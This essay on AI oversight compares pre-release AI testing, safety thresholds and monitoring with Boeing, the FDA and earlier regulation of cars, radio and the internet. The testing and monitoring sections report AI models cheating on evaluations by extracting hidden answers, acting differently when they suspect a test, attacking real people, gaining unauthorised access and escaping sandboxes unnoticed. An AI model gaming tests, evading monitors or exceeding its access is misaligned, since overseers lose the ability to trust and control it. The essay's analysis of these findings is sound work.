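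Boeing had good commercial reasons to present the MAX as a small change. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly it without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed any. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA also let the MAX keep an older cockpit warning system, after Boeing estimated that meeting the modern standard would cost over $10 billion. The agency approved the aircraft in March 2017.

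On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and Boeing started work on a software fix. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying. Nineteen weeks after the first crash, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

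The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again 20 months after grounding it. The plane's MCAS flight-control software now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and pilots need simulator training. In 2019, a panel of regulators from several countries concluded that when the FAA first certified the plane, it paid too little attention to how the changes from earlier 737s affected the aircraft as a whole. That certification took over five years, so lack of time was not the main problem.

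### Approving changes in advance

An American medical device maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for each significant change to an approved device. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves a set of future changes in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says these plans may suit AI devices designed to change over time.

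The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again.

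Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided the software still detects at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The company would need a new submission to make the software detect pneumonia too.

This fits AI's pace better than reviewing every version, but it works only for software with a narrow job that a fixed test can cover. The maker of a general chatbot can't list everything people will use the next version for.

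### How long outside testers get

Before releasing a top AI model, developers often give outside testers an early version to check for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping people make biological weapons. The testers report their findings to the company, which usually decides whether to release the model. METR (2026) says in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

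In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the published testing times up to April 2026, then spot-checked the results. The table gives the longest testing period listed for each model released since the start of 2025. CAISI is the US government's testing centre, AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

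| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
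| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median testing time is eight days, but companies often don't disclose testing times, so the other models may have had more or less. A code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most such tests. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and its evaluation took three weeks.

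The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in ten months, after a two-month initial check. Even the emergency review of the first Covid-19 vaccine took three weeks. But drug reviewers mostly study the results of finished trials, while AI testers have to produce their own evidence in the time they get. AI companies also run their own tests, often for longer. A company now releases about four newer models in the time a ten-month review of each model would take.

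In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that testers given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, for instance, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long. But during a longer testing period, the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work on an older version.

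Testers may not get access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. AISI had also paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

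Testers who work inside a company don't have to start again with each release. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has given METR access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that continuous assessment avoids repeated set-up, while a fixed period is easier to plan but may end before the assessors have seen enough.

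### When companies test again

Some company safety frameworks set a point at which a model needs new tests. Several early versions used growth in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods:

| Framework | Growth that triggers new tests | Time that triggers new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | 3 months of further training |
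| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold | 6 months of further training and other improvements |

If training computation grows fourfold a year and better methods make it six times as effective, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. At that rate, it would double in 2.6 months, quadruple in 5.2 and grow sixfold in 6.8. A company now typically releases a new top model every 2.3 months, so if new tests were required only when effective compute had quadrupled, it could release two models before then, although companies usually test major releases anyway.

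The companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The report relies partly on experience with Anthropic's earlier models to argue that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws.

METR used similar reasoning when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from models like GPT-5, with no risky changes to its design or training incentives. This approach saves time, but it has the same weakness as 510(k), because a long series of small steps can end in a model very unlike the one that testers examined thoroughly.

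### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon shows how a test can stop working. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

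Models also increasingly consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This may also affect their behavior. In Anthropic's own audit, awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

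peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely changed. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are in a simulation. During an AISI hacking test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

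In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Test results may therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Can quick fixes make up for less testing?

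Developers can also learn about a model by releasing it in stages. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved customers. Each company decides when to give more people access. But early users can miss faults, as they did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter people.

After release, companies monitor how people and agents use the model. Real use exposes faults that testers wouldn't think to look for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that suspicious behaviour can trigger automatic safeguards or human review. If these safeguards and reviews catch problems quickly, less testing before release may be acceptable, because a company can withdraw a faulty model for all its users within days, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX flying again.

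A simple estimate of the harm from a fault is

people harmed = N × r × (d + c)

where N is the number of daily users, r is the chance that the fault harms a given user on a given day, d is the number of days before anyone notices, and c is the number of days needed to correct it. With 100 million users and a one-in-a-million risk, the fault harms 100 people a day. If the company notices in two days and fixes it in one, that is 300 people. If it takes 200 days to notice, the total is about 20,000, even with a one-day fix.

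AI companies can be slow to detect problems with their own models. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test. Anthropic found out only in August, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had released Opus 4.6 and three newer top models.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least secure of AISI's simulated computer systems, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor, which couldn't read the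 model's reasoning, caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Correcting a model quickly doesn't help people who have already been harmed. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, withdrawing it the next day won't stop the outbreak. To prevent that kind of harm, a company has to find the danger before release or limit who can use the model. The same applies to models that people can download, because the company can't withdraw them.

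## How long law took to catch up with cars, radio and the internet, and where AI stands

Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, seven years before Ford began selling the Model T, but American carmakers didn't have to meet national safety standards until 1968. So the law was either early for the car or 60 years late, depending on the date chosen. People who say that the law caught up with a technology may mean any of four things:

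- Courts settle disputes about the technology using rules they already have.
- A legislature passes the first statute written for it.
- A legislature passes a comprehensive regime, which covers the technology's main dangers and puts an agency in charge.
- The regime's main duties take effect, so that officials can punish anyone who breaks them.

The legal lag counts only the time to the first statute, which is often narrow and fairly easy to pass.

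### Cars

Some early rules for cars were older than the petrol car. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for steam engines on roads, limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament exempted light vehicles from these rules in 1896.

Connecticut's law set speed limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere, with fines of up to $200, according to Transportation History's *1901* (2024). A driver who met a frightened horse had to stop. The speed limits were hard to enforce because there was no accurate way to measure speed, according to Today in CT History (2019).

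Driver licensing spread slowly across the US states. A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), dates the earliest licence laws to 1903, in Massachusetts and Missouri, but Missouri didn't test its drivers until 1952. Only 24 states required a licence in 1930, according to Elizabeth Nix on the History Channel's website. The last state, South Dakota, began issuing them in 1954.

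Meanwhile, courts had to decide who was responsible for a defective car. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his Buick collapsed. Another firm had made the wheel from bad wood, but Buick could have found the fault by inspecting it. Buick argued that it had sold the car to a dealer, not to MacPherson. An 1842 English precedent about a mail coach generally barred injured people from suing a company they had no contract with.

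In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected that defence. He ruled that a maker owes a duty of care to people other than the buyer if it knows they will use the product and the product will clearly endanger people when badly made. The rule applied to far more than cars, and other states' courts adopted it over the next few decades.

Traffic rules still differed from state to state. With about 20,000 people a year dying on the roads, the US commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, called a national conference in 1924. The conference produced the Uniform Vehicle Code in 1926, but the code was only a model, and states adopted parts of it at their own pace.

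Nearly all these rules were for drivers. Carmakers and many safety officials blamed crashes on bad driving, and no federal agency set standards for the car itself. That changed after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965 and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. The company's president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966. By September Congress had passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a single vote against it in either house. The first standards, which required seat belts, applied to cars built from January 1968.

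Few people wore seat belts, and no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. That year the federal government told carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts unless states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. Carmakers that had resisted regulation now lobbied states to pass belt laws, hoping to avoid the cost of airbags.

### Radio

Disasters at sea sped up the first radio laws. In 1909 a wireless operator's distress calls helped save about 1,500 people after another ship rammed the liner *Republic* off Massachusetts. The next year Congress required ships carrying 50 or more people on longer voyages to have a radio and a skilled operator. The Radio Act of 1912, passed four months after the *Titanic* sank, required anyone who transmitted to get a licence from the commerce secretary.

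Congress had written the 1912 Act for ships, the navy and amateurs sending messages to each other. Public broadcasting began in 1920, and within three years the country had more than 500 stations, many of which interfered with one another. Hoover tried to keep order by assigning each station a frequency. In 1923 a court ruled that he couldn't refuse anyone a licence. In 1926 the Zenith company moved its Chicago station to a frequency he hadn't assigned. Another court found that he had no power to stop it, and the attorney general agreed in July.

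Almost 200 new stations went on air in the next seven months, while some existing ones changed frequency or raised their power. That November an Illinois judge used old ideas about property and unfair competition to protect the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer that was drowning it out. In February 1927 Congress passed a new Radio Act, which set up a commission that could refuse licences and assign frequencies. The commission moved most stations to new frequencies in November 1928. The Communications Act of 1934 kept most of these rules and put radio, telephones and telegraphs under one permanent agency.

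Radio got comprehensive regulation much sooner than cars, largely because broadcasters wanted it. Interference ruined their product, whereas a carmaker lost little when another company sold a dangerous car. Broadcasters had asked Hoover for regulation at a series of conferences starting in 1922.

### The internet

Courts had begun applying old defamation law to online services before the mass market for the internet opened in 1995. In 1991 a judge treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which isn't normally responsible for the contents of its books. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival service, Prodigy, like a newspaper because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

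Congress reversed that result in February 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate. The same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, but the Supreme Court struck down most of that part in 1997 because it also restricted adults' speech. Congress passed two narrower laws in 1998. One protects websites from copyright claims if they remove infringing material when notified, and the other restricts the collection of data from children under 13.

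American law then stayed narrow partly by choice. The Clinton administration announced in 1997 that the private sector should lead and government should avoid undue restrictions. Supporters credit Section 230 with making social networks possible. Critics say it protects companies far larger and more influential than any Congress had in mind when it passed the law, before Google and Facebook existed.

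The European Union had a general data protection law from 1995, but drafting began in 1990, before the web was public. The Commission proposed a replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in January 2012. Companies lobbied hard, and members of the European Parliament submitted nearly 4,000 amendments. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance gave the proposal new momentum. The EU adopted it in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018.

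The EU moved faster with its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and the risks of large platforms. The European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, and it applied in full from February 2024. The Commission did not issue its first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X, until December 2025, two years after opening the case.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best-known language model was GPT-3. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because their makers don't know what customers will use them for.

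EU governments had started adding general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act before ChatGPT appeared. They agreed on their version six days after its launch, but left the Commission to settle the details of the rules for general-purpose AI later. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for makers of these models to its own version. France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European companies. Negotiators reached a deal that December, under pressure to finish before the 2024 European elections. All makers of general-purpose models have to document them, and those whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train generally also have to assess and reduce serious risks.

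The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force in August 2024 but applied in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027.

The high-risk duties needed technical standards, which tell a company how to show that, for example, its hiring software is accurate enough. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would delay those duties. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and digital rights groups accused the Commission of giving in to industry.

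The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU passed it in just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

The amendment also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates the ban to 2 December 2026. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images less than a year earlier.

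### How many models came out in the meantime

Between the December 2023 deal and the start of the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released four new top models, by the count used earlier for release intervals. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after those duties began. The high-risk duties apply from December 2027, four years after the deal. OpenAI has already released 12 top models since the deal, and at the 2026 pace it would release about five more by then, or about 17 generations in all. If only whole-number versions count as generations, the total would be nearly four.

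The high count doesn't make the high-risk duties obsolete. An employer can discriminate against job applicants whichever model it uses, so a rule against that discrimination doesn't depend on the model's version.

The dates matter more where the Act treats old and new products differently. Makers of general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 will have been retired by then, so the duties will never apply to them. By contrast, a high-risk system already on sale before the new deadline is exempt only until its design changes significantly, which in AI may not take long.

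Limits based on training computation also go out of date because training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 operations in December 2023 would need about 3 × 10^23 two years later. A law with a fixed limit would therefore miss new models as able as those it was meant to cover. The Commission can change the EU's limit without a new statute.

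### American states and Congress

Courts and legislatures were dealing with AI well before any American law covered frontier models. In 2019 Illinois passed a law on employers' use of AI to assess video interviews. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

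California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers test their largest AI models and be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice and signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. From 2027 a state agency has to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

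Congress has passed narrow AI laws, including a 2025 ban on publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent, but no comprehensive one. Of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026, none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The broadest bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft. It would give AI companies a duty of care but would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe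 models* (2026).

President Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. This approach relies on existing rules, although his administration also set up voluntary testing by executive order in June 2026.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes one contender's plan for mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee on AI. In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complains that the Senate is acting too slowly and says Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even with 56, they would be four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

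### Waiting or acting early

The case for waiting is that early lawmakers often guess wrong about what a technology will become. Congress wrote the 1912 Radio Act for messages between ships and shore, and it failed once broadcasting began. The first draft of the AI Act had no provisions for the models that soon dominated the field, and the EU set deadlines that its own standards bodies couldn't meet. Courts can work out rules from real disputes. Cardozo's rule has lasted because he based it on danger and knowledge, not on anything particular to cars. The economist Thomas Hazlett argues that if Congress hadn't stepped in, courts could also have settled radio interference by treating frequencies as property.

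But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and delay can lead to many deaths. The US road safety agency estimates that safety features in vehicles, chiefly seat belts, saved more than 600,000 people between 1960 and 2012. Ford offered belts as an option from the mid-1950s, more than a decade before the government required them. Waiting also lets an industry build its business on the absence of rules. It helps only if someone uses the time to learn, and the government left research on leaded petrol to the industry for 40 years. If AI models keep changing every few months, lawmakers who wait for the technology to settle may wait indefinitely.

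Whether to pass a law early or wait depends mainly on whether the harm or the law would be harder to undo. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the client can sue, and a court can work out what the company should have done. A lawsuit can't undo a pandemic, so an early rule against helping people make biological weapons is worth having even if its first version is clumsy.

Legislators can also pass a law early and plan to revise it. In 1927 Congress gave the radio commission its main licensing powers for only one year, then renewed them until 1929, when it made them permanent. California's yearly review has a similar purpose. But each revision also gives companies a new chance to weaken the law.

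### Is law always slower than technology?

The table gives the four dates for each technology and how many years each fell before (−) or after (+) the start of its mass market. For radio, the mass market starts with broadcasting.

| Technology | Mass market | Courts apply old rules | First statute | Comprehensive regime | Main duties take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 1908 | 1916 (+8) | 1901 (−7) | 1966 (+58) | 1968 (+60) |
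| Radio (US) | 1920 | 1926 (+6) | 1910 (−10) | 1927 (+7) | 1928 (+8) |
| Internet (US, then EU) | 1995 | 1991 (−4) | 1996 (+1) | 2016 (+21) | 2018 (+23) |
| AI (US and Canada, then EU) | 2022 | 2024 (+2) | 2019 (−3) | 2024 (+2) | 2027 (+5) |

The court dates are those of well-known early cases, since general law applies to a technology from the first day. The internet's regime is the GDPR, and using the Digital Services Act instead would add six years to each of the internet's last two figures. The last date for AI is the main deadline for high-risk systems, which the EU has already moved once.

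The first statutes on cars, radio and AI came before those technologies reached a mass market, and the first internet statute came ten months after. The common claim that law is always slower than technology is therefore wrong for first statutes. It is much closer to the truth for comprehensive regimes, though the AI Act came sooner after its technology reached a mass market than any of the others did.

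AI's short lag depends partly on the start date, because the Commission began work on the Act before ChatGPT's release. Counted from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, the lag is 12 years, longer than radio's lag from the start of broadcasting. The table also shows only how long the first place took to act, and most places take much longer. Missouri required drivers to have a licence in 1903, about half a century before South Dakota did.

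## When institutions moved fast, and what made it possible

Congress took almost 60 years after the first Model T to regulate the safety of car design, but it created an agency for airport security only ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table shows how long five quick responses took. The last column shows how many new top models an AI company would release in the same time at the 2026 pace.

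| Case | Start | Result | Time | New AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security | Attacks, September 2001 | New agency, November 2001 | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Swine flu | Virus identified, February 1976 | Vaccination begins, October 1976 | 7.5 months | 3 |
| Covid-19 | Gene sequence published, January 2020 | First US vaccine authorised, December 2020 | 11 months | 5 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists call for a pause, July 1974 | US guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | 10 |
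| Ozone layer | Antarctic ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 12 |

### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines normally take ten years or more to develop. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around 11 January 2020, and by 13 January researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. On 11 December the FDA authorised another vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use.

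The developers went through the usual stages but overlapped them. Companies normally finish one trial before paying for the next, and build up production only once approval looks likely. In 2020 they started later trials before earlier ones had finished, and made doses while the trials were still running. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* reports that the US government put more than $18 billion into developing vaccines and buying doses before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers bore much of the loss. For example, the government promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, whose vaccine the FDA never authorised. The FDA also advised on trial design and reviewed results as they came in.

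The pandemic made the trials faster, because a vaccine trial can't end until enough participants have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people who got a placebo caught Covid-19, compared with eight who got the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). With a rarer disease, it might have taken years to reach 170 cases.

The eleven-month figure also excludes most of the research. *Monkey pox* notes that scientists had already studied other coronaviruses for 50 years and mRNA vaccines for at least a decade. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that work on two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had shown which part of the virus to target.

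Trials of this size could still miss very rare harms, but monitoring also worked quickly. US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021, about six weeks after the FDA authorised it, when six women among nearly seven million recipients had developed an unusual kind of blood clot.

### Britain's RECOVERY trial

Doctors also needed to know which existing drugs helped Covid-19 patients. Researchers at Oxford began drafting the protocol for a trial called RECOVERY on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient ten days later, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. By 8 June they had enrolled 11,303 patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that patients at 176 hospitals received usual care, either alone or with one of four drugs.

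On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were already prescribing, didn't help. They could drop a drug that failed and test another without setting up a new trial.

*Pandemic preparedness* attributes the speed to Britain's centralised National Health Service. Elsewhere, many researchers ran small, separate trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in Covid-19 drug trials worldwide belonged to randomised trials large enough to give a clear answer.

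### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey tumour virus, and colleagues worried that bacteria carrying such DNA could spread cancer. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about 80 people discussed the dangers over beer until midnight.

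In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains that the attendees sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment.

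The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It paid for much of the research, so it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants without a new law. Private companies could ignore the guidelines. The NIH began loosening the rules in the late 1970s, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

Critics objected that scientists had judged the risks of their own work and left biological weapons off the agenda. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments while a panel of residents looked into them.

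### The ozone layer

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40% in about a decade. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the loss. Governments had already been discussing the ozone layer for years, and had signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before the finding was published. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

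The first limits would only have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but the treaty included a quick way to tighten them. For chemicals it already covered, a two-thirds majority that also met certain other conditions could set stricter limits, which bound every member, including those that had voted against them. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

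In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for the transition.

### Airport security after September 2001

On the day of the September 11 attacks in 2001, American officials used existing powers to ground all civilian flights. That November, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace the private companies that screened passengers. The agency met the deadline by hiring more than 50,000 people, but the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to over $700 million.

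It is much less clear how well the screening works. In undercover tests that became public in 2015, screeners missed fake weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody has hijacked an American airliner since 2001, but that is weak evidence that the screening works, because hijackings in the United States were already rare and passengers have become more likely to fight back.

Some of the new measures were far better value than others. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. Garrick Blalock and colleagues found that baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%. They estimated that about 129 people died on the roads in the last three months of 2002 because travellers drove instead of flying.

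### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. The next month President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, so in August Congress made the government liable for any injuries. Vaccination began in October.

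By December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated and the virus had not spread. But doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

Estimates of the harm vary. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, while *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, a later review, gives 4.9 to 5.9. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that over 45 million people were vaccinated, which at those rates implies roughly 220 to 450 extra cases. It also notes that some later studies found no proven link.

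Two officials who helped run the programme argue in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the benefits would have far outweighed this risk if the virus had spread. That is probably true, but the government could have stored the doses until there was evidence that the virus was spreading. In a review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in a single step both to make the vaccine and to use it.

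### Which conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the conditions when each response began. The judgements are rough, and most of these cases are well known because they went well, so the comparison can't prove which conditions matter most.

| Case | Clear target | Few actors | Money | Legal powers | Preparation | Planned revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
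| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | Little needed | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Airport security | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Swine flu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI | No | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Partly | No |

The swine flu response had most of the advantages of the successful cases, but officials hadn't planned a point at which to reconsider. The ozone negotiators had no existing power to limit CFCs worldwide, but they could start with a weak treaty because they had made it easy to strengthen.

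A few organisations do most of the riskiest AI work, as was the case with recombinant DNA in 1974. But the biologists had no products on sale when they paused, whereas AI companies have customers and competitors. Governments also have no agreed measure of when an AI model is too dangerous to release, whereas vaccine trials could count the people who fell ill.

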